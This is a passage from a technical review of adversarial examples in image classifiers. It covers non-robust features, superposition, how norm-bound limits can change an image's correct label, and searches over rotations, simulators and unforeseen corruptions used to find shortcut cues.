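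| ℓ∞ limit | Ordinary classifier | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

So with an ordinary classifier and the usual limit of 8/255, nearly every perturbation changes something that independently trained copies of the classifier also respond to. With a smaller limit or an adversarially trained classifier, many perturbations do not. Nakkiran was right that the result depends on the search, and changing the size limit alone is enough to alter it.

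Crawford and colleagues also used a check that takes less computation. They applied small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes, of the kind they had used in training, to the altered images. Images from an ordinary search kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while images made by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time and went back to the original label 85.7% of the time. They warn that the two kinds of perturbation probably lie on a continuum, and that their score may fail where repeated training runs give very different classifiers.

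### Are the patterns real features?

Li and colleagues accept that the patterns help an ordinary classifier, but deny that this makes them truly useful. A meaningless mark stamped on every frog photograph would also help a classifier predict "frog". They think a real feature should be useful to many kinds of learning, so they trained networks without labels on images containing only non-robust features. They used three training methods: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to each network's internal activations.

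They report accuracy as a fraction of what the same method achieves with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest result across the methods was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust features. Ilyas and colleagues' figures for ordinary supervised training had been almost equal, at 0.823 for non-robust features and 0.854 for robust ones. Perturbations transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but badly between networks trained by different methods, even when the networks had the same design.

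These experiments narrow the account by showing that whether a model picks up the patterns depends on how it is trained. But Li and colleagues' test of a "real" feature is stricter than a search for cues requires. If a deployed classifier was trained with labels and relies on a pattern that only such training picks up, the pattern still affects its answers. Li and colleagues call the patterns shortcuts, which are what a tester hopes to find.

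### Superposition

Neither side in this debate explains how a network represents these patterns internally, or why small changes to them have such large effects. A newer explanation is superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has dimensions. A layer with 20 numbers can hold 20 features without overlap, each as its own direction at right angles to the rest. If it holds 100, some directions must overlap, and activating one feature then slightly activates others. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

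aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ),

where aⱼ is the true strength of feature j, vⱼ is its direction, and the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is called interference. It stays small on ordinary inputs, which activate few features at a time. A search can activate many features slightly, so that their small contributions add up.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Such networks pack in more features when fewer are active at once, so the researchers could control superposition by changing the data. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. The effect also ran in the other direction, since adversarial training reduced superposition.

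The evidence from real networks is weaker because nobody can control superposition there or measure it directly. Gorton and Lewis looked for indirect evidence by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to represent the internal activations of ResNet18, an image classifier, as a small number of active features. Its reconstruction errors were smaller on adversarially trained versions of the classifier, as expected if those versions had less superposition. In the classifier's last stage, images altered by projected gradient descent activated 351 of these features on average, compared with 126 for unaltered images. These results fit the theory but, as Gorton and Lewis acknowledge, don't show how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

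Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the perturbations themselves. In their synthetic task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence, so they can recalculate the answer after any change instead of assuming that a small change preserves it. They worked out the best possible perturbation from the directions in a trained network. Projected gradient descent found perturbations close to it, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match, and random directions give 0). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful perturbation.

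The same work offers another explanation of transfer. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of perturbations transferred. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the networks converged on nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Ilyas and colleagues attributed transfer to separately trained networks learning the same fragile patterns. Here every input is legitimate evidence, and the networks share only the way their features overlap.

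Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, by compressing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into a layer with only two numbers. A perturbation that turned "truck" into "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. Across attacks, the predicted and observed effects on classes other than the original and the target had a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers for the ten classes, it fell to 0.16. The two-number layer also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 89.3% to 58.7%. In some networks without a deliberately narrowed layer, strong weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, brought the correlation up to 0.79. The authors conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. Their image experiments measure overlap only at the final layer, so they could miss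 superposition in earlier layers.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this work back to non-robust features. Elimadi used the same kind of toy network but chose in advance which features would be fragile, multiplying 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels tested, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, including at two levels where ordinary training dropped none. That would explain why adversarial training reduces superposition, since the network has fewer features to pack together.

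The exact match is less surprising given the network's task, which is to reconstruct its inputs with the smallest squared error. A feature 30 times weaker contributes about 900 times less to that error, so the network can drop it with little effect. The task also has no class labels, so "non-robust" here means only faint, whereas Ilyas and colleagues use it for features that are faint but predictive of a label. Elimadi describes the setup as an approximation and leaves real networks to future work.

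If superposition explains much of the vulnerability of real classifiers, perturbations will be harder to interpret. A perturbation that changes a classifier's label from "dog" to "frog" might work by slightly activating dozens of features that are unrelated to frogs but overlap with "frog" inside the network. Someone who searched the noise for a single frog pattern could then miss the many small cues that changed the label.

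### Patterns without names

The relabelling experiments are good evidence that a search can find predictive patterns nobody suspected. Ilyas and colleagues chose a norm and a limit but proposed no pattern, and the search still produced images from which a new classifier learned to recognise real animals.

Ilyas and colleagues could not describe the patterns their classifier learned, whereas DeGrave and colleagues could point to the laterality marker on a chest X-ray, swap it and measure the effect. Their evidence is the test accuracy of a classifier trained on a whole collection of altered images, and no single image reveals what it learned. The pattern for "frog" might be the fine texture of frog skin, which is arguably part of the task, or a trace of how people photographed and compressed pictures of frogs, which is not. The test accuracy is compatible with either, so we can't tell from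 it whether the search has found a shortcut. Ilyas and colleagues argue that no explanation of a classifier that relies on such patterns can be both faithful to the classifier and meaningful to people.

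## When the norm ball misjudges what matters

A norm-ball search counts every changed answer as a mistake by the model. This relies on the label-preservation assumption, that no permitted change alters the correct answer. Few people would dispute that assumption with an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255. As the limit grows, the ball starts to include pictures of something else, and a model that changes its answer may be right.

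Choosing a norm and a limit therefore also means guessing which features matter. If a permitted change can erase a feature, the tester is in effect treating that feature as irrelevant to the task. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when the guess is wrong in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

### Two kinds of failure

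They assume an oracle, O, that gives the correct label for any image, or the symbol ⊥ if the image shows nothing from any class. In practice, the oracle is a group of people. Let f be the classifier, x an image it classifies correctly, and x* an altered version of x with ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

- A sensitivity failure occurs if f(x*) ≠ f(x), although O(x*) = O(x).
- An invariance failure occurs if f(x*) = f(x), although O(x*) ≠ O(x) and O(x*) ≠ ⊥.

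Tramèr and colleagues leave the condition on O out of their formal definition of the first kind, as is usual in the field. They state it separately as the assumption behind the definition.

An ordinary search compares the model's answer with the original label, so it can detect only sensitivity failures. If the correct answer has changed, the search scores the model the wrong way round:

| | Correct answer unchanged | Correct answer changed |
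|---|---|---|
| Model's answer unchanged | Model is right, and passes | Invariance failure, but the model passes |
| Model's answer changed | Sensitivity failure, and the model fails | Model may be right, but fails |

Masters and colleagues tested co-folding models for invariance failures by giving them mutated proteins. For images, *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced the idea without limiting the size of the change. Tramèr and colleagues added a limit because, without one, any digit that a model misreads as an 8 would count as an altered 8.

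The condition on ⊥ excludes images that no longer show anything. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered CIFAR-10 photographs until they looked like coloured noise, yet the classifier kept its original answer with almost complete confidence. That is also a failure, but the altered images have no new correct answer.

### Digits that people read differently

Tramèr and colleagues ran their experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels. They chose it because it was the only image collection on which anyone had trained models to withstand large perturbations. They altered the digits without using any of the models they would later test. For the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels, they worked as follows:

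1. Take a test digit, say an 8, and gather the training digits with other labels.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize those digits within fixed limits, such as 20 degrees of rotation, and pick the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. Suppose it is a 3.
3. Group the differing pixels into clusters and apply different combinations of clusters to the 8, since erasing part of its left side may be enough.
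4. Use a trained image generator to judge which result looks most like a real 3.

The successful alterations changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average. For the ℓ∞ norm, the researchers instead moved every pixel towards a chosen digit of another class, as far as the limit allowed. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new label.

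| Alteration | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ limit 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ limit 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ limit 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ limit 0.4, by hand | 88% |

At a perturbation limit of 0.4, the program turned a digit into a different one less than half as often as a person with an image editor did. The program's success rate therefore greatly understates how often the norm ball around a digit contains a different digit.

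### How a proof can coexist with wrong answers

One of the models came with a certificate of robustness, a mathematical proof that the model would give at least 87% of test digits their original label under every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the automated examples at that limit, the model agreed with people only 60% of the time (the paper's detailed results give 63%). On the handmade ones it agreed 12% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

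The proof is correct. It establishes that, for 87% of test digits,

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 0.4,

where y is the label of the unaltered digit. It doesn't mention O(x + δ), the correct label after the change. Anyone who reads the 87% as accuracy on altered digits has added the label-preservation assumption, which is false at this limit. The model kept the original label for 96% of the automated examples, in line with its certificate, and was wrong wherever people had switched to another digit.

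A simple classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose every pixel is either black (0) or white (1), which is nearly true of MNIST. A program that rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying the image undoes every change smaller than 0.5, so no change of up to 0.4 can affect its answer. But such a change can fade the old strokes to 0.6 and add new ones at 0.4, and a person may then read a different digit.

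The other robust models had the same problem. The table shows how often three models agreed with people on digits that people had relabelled. Other researchers designed the Binary-ABS model to be robust on MNIST.

| Model | ℓ0 | ℓ∞ limit 0.3 | ℓ∞ limit 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ limit 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

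The ordinary network also did poorly on the ℓ∞ examples, so robust training can't be the only cause, but it did make the problem worse. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of models with increasing ℓ∞ limits, agreement with people fell as the limit rose, and even limits below 0.1 left models more prone to invariance failures than an ordinary network. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had already reported that robust classifiers were more vulnerable to these failures.

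A model this rigid can still score well on ordinary test images, and Tramèr and colleagues use a small invented task to explain why. The correct label depends only on the sign of x₁, which is always 0.5 or −0.5. A second input, x₂, is always 1 or −1. It has almost no connection with the label in general, but nearly always matches it in the dataset because whoever assembled the data removed unusual cases. A classifier that uses only x₂ is right on nearly all the test data and withstands every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.99. But changing x₁ by just over 0.5 reverses the correct label.

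Tramèr and colleagues call x₂ an overly robust feature, the counterpart of Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features. They suggest a real example from MNIST, where the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well and an ℓ∞ change of 0.4 does not remove this cue. For a tester, x₂ is a shortcut, like the hospital marker in the invented X-ray classifier. In a search with a limit of 0.99, a model that relies on x₂ would get a nearly perfect score, while a model that correctly relies on x₁ would fail.

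### Larger images

These results date from 2020 and concern small greyscale images of digits, with a perturbation limit about 13 times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues expected the same trade-off to appear in other image datasets once researchers could train strongly robust models for them, and later work partly supports this.

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) treated a limit of 8/255 as safe on CIFAR-10 but saw a problem at 16/255, where a perturbed frog can look partly like a deer. Training a model to call such images frogs lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. With standard adversarial training, raising the limit from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced that accuracy from 81.1% to 64.9%.

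Even a limit of 8/255 allows some changes that leave an image no longer clearly matching its original label. When Bartoldson and colleagues attacked their record-holding CIFAR-10 model at that limit, it misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled those images. The researchers counted an image as valid only if at least two of the four labellers, or one confident person, still gave it the original label. By this standard 727 were invalid, so more than a quarter of the search's apparent successes were not clear mistakes. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the human labellers gave the same "wrong" answer as the model. Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The exact figures are uncertain because the only human labellers were three members of the team that built the model, but the effect is large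 enough to matter.

On larger photographs, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used an ℓ2 limit of 30. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130, and random changes of size 30 don't stop people recognising what a picture shows. But when an adversarially trained network guided the search, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. The researchers could also steer people towards a chosen category, which people picked 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Changes of the same size guided by an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. The limit of 30 is generous, though, at about five times the largest ℓ2 change possible within the usual ImageNet ℓ∞ limit of 4/255.

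Whether a small perturbation preserves the correct answer depends partly on the model that guides the search. A tester can be fairly confident that it does when the model is an ordinary classifier. Searches guided by a robust classifier tend to produce changes that people also respond to, so someone has to check whether the correct answer is still the same.

### Why a perfect measure would solve the task

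A tester might hope to avoid the problem with a better measure of distance. Tramèr and colleagues call a measure aligned with the oracle if, for every input x, all inputs with the same correct label as x are closer to x than any input with a different label. Their Lemma 4 states that constructing such a measure is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. To prove this, suppose first that somebody has an aligned measure for handwritten digits:

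1. Collect one correctly labelled example of each digit, ten in all.
2. Take a new image whose label is unknown. It has some correct label, say 7.
3. The example of a 7 shares this label and the other nine examples don't. Because the measure is aligned, the new image is closer to the 7 than to any of the others.
4. The label of the nearest example is therefore correct, and the same reasoning works for every other digit.

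Suppose instead that somebody has a perfect classifier. They can set the distance between two inputs to 0 if the classifier gives both the same label, and to 1 otherwise. This measure is aligned, so anyone who can solve either problem can solve the other.

A similar argument applies to perturbation sets. If the set around each labelled example contained every input with the same correct answer and no others, one could classify a new image by checking which example's set it belonged to. Sets this accurate would already contain a complete account of what matters to the task, so a tester who hoped to learn from the search which features are irrelevant would have to know that before building the sets. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the related point that two things are similar only in respects that somebody has picked out.

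### What a rough measure can still do

The lemma is a limited problem for a tester, who doesn't need a perfect measure. For a changed answer to count as a mistake, every perturbation in the set must preserve the correct answer, but the set can leave out most of the perturbations that do. The set of all perturbations smaller than 1/255 nearly meets this condition, even though it is useless for classifying digits. Leaving out perturbations makes the search miss cues but doesn't cause false alarms.

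The tester can also check what the correct answer is after the search, because people can say what a particular image shows without being able to write down a rule that covers all images. Bartoldson and colleagues needed labels only for the images their model got wrong. The search would still be useful even with a complete list of correct answers, because that list wouldn't show which cues a given model uses.

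Some researchers have tried to build better measures from labelled data. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, start from the fact that a change is risky if it moves an image towards images of another class. They compare each change δ to an image x with up to 50 training images from every other class, and score it as

max over those images x̃ of ⟨δ, u⟩ / (½‖x̃ − x‖),

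where u is the direction from x to x̃, ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far the change moves in that direction, and negative values count as zero. A change that goes halfway to an image of another class scores 1.

They tested the measure on ImageNet with 150 kinds and strengths of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, which they assumed preserve the label. For changes that alter the label, they used the full difference between two photographs of different classes. Any ℓ∞ limit that excluded these differences also excluded many of the corruptions. With the new measure, a single limit excluded the differences and admitted most of the corruptions, though heavy weather effects still scored high. This is an improvement, but replacing one photograph with another is an easy change to detect.

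The measure also depends on the training data, which is a serious drawback when looking for shortcuts. In the COVID-19 X-ray collections, the hospitals' lettering correlated with the diagnosis. Moving from a positive film towards the negative ones would then change the lettering as well as the lungs, so a swapped marker would count as a step towards a different diagnosis, and the tester's definition of what matters would include the shortcut.

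Measures based on neural networks are circular in another way. To generate perturbations that preserve the label, Addepalli and colleagues used a learned measure of how similar two images look to people. The usual version, built on an ordinary network, failed to separate changes that preserved the label from those that altered it. A version built on an adversarially trained network succeeded, but that network was trained on norm-ball perturbations.

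### Whether small changes need a motivating case

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had noticed this circularity earlier, but their main objection was to something more basic, the rules that papers set for attackers. Nearly all of the more than fifty defense papers they surveyed gave the attacker a random test image and a norm limit. They argued that such a rule needs at least one realistic case to motivate it, and they found no compelling case in which the changed input must be indistinguishable from the original. For example, someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture to evade detection because the viewers won't mind, and someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

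They added that norms are a poor guide even to what people notice. A one-pixel shift is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change by any of the usual norms. To show how much a norm ball leaves out, they took the MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues had trained with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, and altered only background pixels more than two pixels away from the digit. The digits stayed readable, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a single random line across the image also fooled the model, after a median of six attempts.

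Gilmer and colleagues directed this criticism at work on security and exempted research with other aims. But someone searching for cues also needs a reason for the chosen limit on perturbation size. A tester of X-ray classifiers wants to know what will happen when the hospital, the machine or the lettering changes, and a limit of 8/255 has no particular connection to those changes.

The usual reply is that a small ball sets a useful minimum standard. Gilmer and colleagues themselves note that it lets researchers apply a known label to nearby inputs, which gives them many test cases without further labeling. Addepalli and colleagues consider small-norm changes a crucial part of the problem, though not all of it. Ian Goodfellow, who helped introduce the fast gradient sign method and co-wrote the 2018 paper with Gilmer, added a note to it defending small-norm studies as basic research if they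 expose fundamental shortcomings in networks. According to the same paper, Goodfellow and his colleagues had meant the norm ball as a toy problem, hoping its solutions would carry over to other problems, but by 2018 the solutions did not seem to have done so.

The reply is sound when the ball is used as a test. If a change preserves the correct answer, a model that changes its answer is wrong, whether or not an attacker is involved. The reply is weaker when the ball is used as a training target, since Tramèr and colleagues found that training even with small limits made models more prone to invariance failures. The minimum standard is also of little use for finding cues, because ordinary classifiers fail it on practically every image. Finding more prominent cues requires larger changes, and the tester then needs a reason other than the size of the changes to believe that the correct answer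 has stayed the same.

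## Searching over rotations, weather and other named transformations

A tester can allow much larger changes by specifying the kind of change. Rotating a photograph of a dog by 20 degrees changes almost every pixel, but the photograph still shows a dog. A transformation family is a named set of changes with adjustable settings, such as rotations by any angle up to 30 degrees. The tester picks the families and the range of each setting, and a program searches for settings, alone or in combination, that make the model fail.

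The program transforms the input x instead of adding a change δ to it. The model receives A(x, δ), where A is the transformation and δ now contains only its settings. A rotation has one setting, the angle. The assumption that the label stays the same now depends on what people know about rotation, not on the size of the change.

### A grid over rotation and shift

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, ran a search of this kind, first publishing it as *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*. They moved the pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, to

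u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + a

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + b,

where θ is an angle of up to 30 degrees either way, and a and b are shifts of up to roughly a tenth of the image's width (3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10). With only three settings, a program can try a full grid. Theirs had 31 angles and five values for each shift, which makes 775 combinations per image. They compared the grid with random choices and with 200 steps of projected gradient descent on the three settings. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary classifiers.

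| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random combination | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Projected gradient descent | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of ten random combinations | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Full grid | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

Projected gradient descent, the usual method, did worse than ten random guesses at finding rotations and shifts that cause errors. The loss over these transformations has many low peaks and flat stretches where a gradient search gets stuck, unlike the loss inside a norm ball. A tester relying on this method would have estimated a CIFAR-10 classifier's worst-case accuracy at 63%, when it was below 3%.

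The grid also revealed failures that a few hand-picked tests would probably miss. The angles at which a classifier mislabels a given image are often scattered, with harmless angles in between. On MNIST, shifts alone reduced accuracy to 89.80% and rotations alone to 70.98%. At least 35% of the digits were therefore classified correctly under every shift alone and every rotation alone, but misclassified under some combination of the two.

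Rotating an image pushes part of it out of the frame and leaves empty corners, which the researchers filled with black. To check whether the lost content caused the failures, they first added a black border wide enough to keep the whole image in the frame. The grid search still reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.81% to 6.55%. However, classifiers trained with black corners did markedly worse when the corners were filled with a mirror image of the picture, and vice versa. A classifier that fails on a rotated image may therefore be responding partly to the corners.

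Newer models still have trouble with such changes. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that shifting an image by one pixel significantly changed leading models' predicted representation of about 40% of test images. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, asked vision-language models, which take both images and text, whether two pictures showed the same object after rotation or rescaling. The models were nearly perfect on photographs but much worse on sketches and symbols, especially after rotation.

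### Searching in a simulator

Rotating an object, rather than a flat photograph of it, requires a three-dimensional model of the object and a renderer, a program that draws the model from any angle. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) describes using this method to search for poses that the image classifier Inception-v3 misclassifies. Turning an object by as little as 8.02 degrees, or moving it by two pixels, could cause a misclassification. The classifier misclassified 83% of the sampled poses for all 15 four-wheeled vehicles in the collection. A pose that causes errors on every vehicle is better evidence of a cue than a perturbation that causes an error on one image.

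Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built 3DB, a general tool for these searches. The user supplies 3D models of objects, backgrounds and a list of "controls", such as pose, zoom and texture. The tool then renders combinations of them and records the classifier's predictions. The researchers tested ResNet-18, a standard ImageNet classifier, on 16 everyday objects.

One experiment placed a coffee mug in 408 surroundings. The classifier did best against skies, fields and mountains, and worst indoors and in cities, where mugs usually are. Accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose, so clutter is a likely explanation. The classifier was also generally accurate on an orange at double size but failed when the enlarged orange was in front of one well-lit mountain scene, which testing zoom and background separately would have missed.

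A failure in a simulator might be caused by the rendering rather than the classifier. To check, Leclerc and colleagues picked five scenes per object that the classifier got right in simulation and five that it got wrong, then rebuilt them in a real room and photographed them. The classifier's success or failure on the photographs matched the simulation 85% of the time, compared with about half the time if the results were unrelated. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as the hammer and the drill.

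The classifier also did worse when the inside of the mug was visible, but the tool had no control for the mug's contents, so further searching could not have explained why. The researchers noticed that mugs in ImageNet usually hold coffee and guessed that the classifier was using the coffee as a cue. To test this, they wrote a new control that filled the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee. The classifier's answer stayed the same across all mixtures for only 20.7% of viewpoints, and it was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. Writing the control and running the test took one researcher less than a day.

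The mug was not an ideal test object, since the classifier recognised the rendered version only 13.4% of the time even on a plain white background, compared with 42.0% for ImageNet's photographs of mugs. The search still showed that the inside of the mug mattered, but a person had to come up with coffee as a possible explanation.

### Defences against kinds of change they were not trained on

Developers can train a model against a kind of change once it is on the list. Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image, and its accuracy under the full grid rose from 2.80% to 69.17%. Training against ℓ∞ changes raised that accuracy only to 6.02%, and on MNIST it lowered the same measure from 26.02% to 1.20%.

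In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) test this more broadly by measuring how well image classifiers withstand kinds of change that their developers did not train against. The first version introduced four new attacks, based on snow, fog, JPEG compression and Gabor noise (a pattern of small striped patches). The later version has 19 attacks, 18 of them new, and scores ImageNet classifiers by their average accuracy under eight of the 19. The snow attack adjusts the intensity of individual flakes, the "wood" attack overlays rings like wood grain, and the "elastic" attack warps the picture.

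All of these attacks run projected gradient descent on the settings, keeping them within a norm ball. The tester still has to choose a limit, but it applies to flakes and rings instead of pixels. The researchers asked people to check that the pictures keep their meaning at the strength used in the attacks. They avoided attacks built on image generators, partly because those are hard to keep within limits.

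| Classifier | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ changes, limit 4/255 | Average over the eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ∞ changes (8/255) | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ2 changes (limit 5) | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |

Training against a norm ball helps a little against the other attacks. A larger, newer network with no such training does better, though an ℓ∞ search defeats it on every image. DINOv2, a large model trained on images without labels, has the best score, 27.7%. In the first version of the work, the researchers also varied the training limit. As they raised it above about 4/255, classifiers kept improving against ℓ∞ changes, but their average performance against six other kinds of change fell.

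Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline, but its advantage in their detailed figures depends on a single attack. The ℓ2-trained network scored 39.7% against JPEG changes and the ℓ∞-trained one 6.9%. Without JPEG, their averages are 10.2% and 10.4%, so a different list of attacks could easily have reversed the recommendation.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how a model does against its worst attack. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Every model did worse than random guessing against its worst attack. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) report in *Position* that the best of them had 3.3% accuracy. They doubt that any single model will withstand all present and future kinds of change, and want developers to plan to update a model quickly when someone discovers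 a new kind.

More recent comparisons are larger but lead to the same conclusion. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers 1,440 training configurations, all using ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, and tests the classifiers on 23 kinds of perturbation. Convolutional networks, an older design, were often the most robust if they had been pretrained on a large labelled dataset. Twelve of the perturbations were norm-ball attacks, and the other eleven were familiar corruptions such as snow, blur and JPEG compression. In this literature, an "unseen" change is one that the developers left out of training but that the researchers who built the test had already thought of.

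Testing familiar transformations can still reveal unexpected weaknesses. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports that mild glass blur, enlargement and elastic warping often reduce vision-language models' accuracy more than noise, compression or colour shifts that look much worse to a person. The suggested explanation is that these models divide an image into patches, which warping disturbs more than colour changes do.

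### What theory can promise about unlisted changes

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) formalize the problem in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. Let S(x) be the set of changed versions of an input x that a developer trained against, and let T(x) be a larger set that contains S(x) and covers the versions the model will be given in use. L_S and L_T are the model's losses under the worst change in each set, averaged over inputs. The developer can estimate L_S but needs to know how much larger L_T might be.

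The answer depends on how far the model's internal features move. If h(x) is the list of features that the model computes from x, its variation over T is

V(h, T) = E[max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂],

where the maximum is over all pairs x₁, x₂ in T(x) and E is the average over the data. Dai and colleagues prove that

L_T − L_S ≤ c · V(h, T),

where c depends on how sharply the loss and the model's final layer respond to the features. If no change in T moves the features much, the loss can't rise much either.

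A developer who doesn't know T can't compute V(h, T). The theory therefore needs an expansion function s, which turns the variation that the developer can measure into a limit on the variation that they can't:

V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)), with s(0) = 0.

This has to hold for every model of the type being considered. If such a function exists, training the model to vary less over S also lowers the limit on its loss under T, even though the developer has never seen T.

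Whether one exists depends on how S and T are related. Dai and colleagues prove that one exists for linear features, under a condition on those features, when S is a norm ball and T adds another norm ball to it. They also prove that none exists in general when S contains only the original image, because every model then has zero variation over S while many have nonzero variation over T.

The same argument applies to a list with a gap. Suppose S contains only changes to the lungs in a chest X-ray, while T also includes changes to the hospital's lettering. A classifier that reads only the lettering has zero variation over S and a large variation over T, so no expansion function can bound the variation over T. A developer could restore the guarantee by assuming that the model doesn't work this way, but a search for shortcuts is meant to test that assumption.

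For one CIFAR-10 classifier trained against ℓ∞ changes, penalising variation during training raised accuracy under the worst of several kinds of change, including warping and recolouring, from 2.48% to 12.59%. It lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 82.83% to 72.91%. The researchers also measured variation in several hundred saved models and found that a straight line could serve as the expansion function between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls. They acknowledge that their bounds can be loose, and that it is unclear whether expansion functions exist for neural networks in general.

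### An open hypothesis or a hidden one

A list of transformations is a hypothesis about which changes shouldn't matter, and other people can check it because each transformation has a name. For example, a radiologist could remove mirroring from a list for chest X-rays because it puts the heart on the wrong side. Names also make the results easier to act on, since a developer who learns that a model fails on mugs seen from above knows what to photograph next, but couldn't learn this from a pattern of faint noise.

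Searching a norm ball also rests on an assumption, that small changes don't matter, but nobody has to specify which features count as small, so the search can find patterns people have no name for. Ilyas and colleagues' classifiers learned to recognise frogs from faint patterns that nobody knew how to describe, and so nobody could have put them on a list to search. Searches over norm balls and over named transformations also seem to expose different weaknesses. When Engstrom and colleagues applied ℓ∞ changes on top of rotations and shifts, the losses in accuracy roughly added up.

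A list of named transformations is usually the better choice for the bold, nameable shortcuts that have caused trouble in medical imaging, because it allows changes large enough to remove them. A norm ball makes more sense for faint traces of a scanner or a compression method. Either search could miss the hospital marker in the invented X-ray classifier, since an ℓ∞ search barely changes the marker and a search over rotation, contrast and blur never swaps one hospital's lettering for another's. But a colleague who reads the list might ask why lettering is missing, and is unlikely to think of lettering when reading a limit of 8/255.

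## Searching with generative models

An image generator learns from a collection of images to produce new ones like them. If it is trained on real X-rays, it can learn that their lettering varies, so the tester doesn't have to think of lettering. The set of all images the generator can produce is a generative search space, and the tester can use it as the perturbation set instead of a norm ball or a list of transformations. The tester chooses the generator and its training images, then searches for images that change the classifier's answer.

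A search that starts from a particular image produces a counterfactual image, a version altered to show what would change the model's answer. In a norm-ball search, the alteration usually looks like noise. A generator has learned to produce images of hearts, eyelids and skin, so it tends to make alterations that a person can describe.

### Moving through a generator's coordinates

A generator G turns a list of numbers, z, into an image G(z). Changing one of these numbers slightly might thicken a stroke or tilt a digit. The search changes z instead of the pixels, and the generator redraws the image each time.

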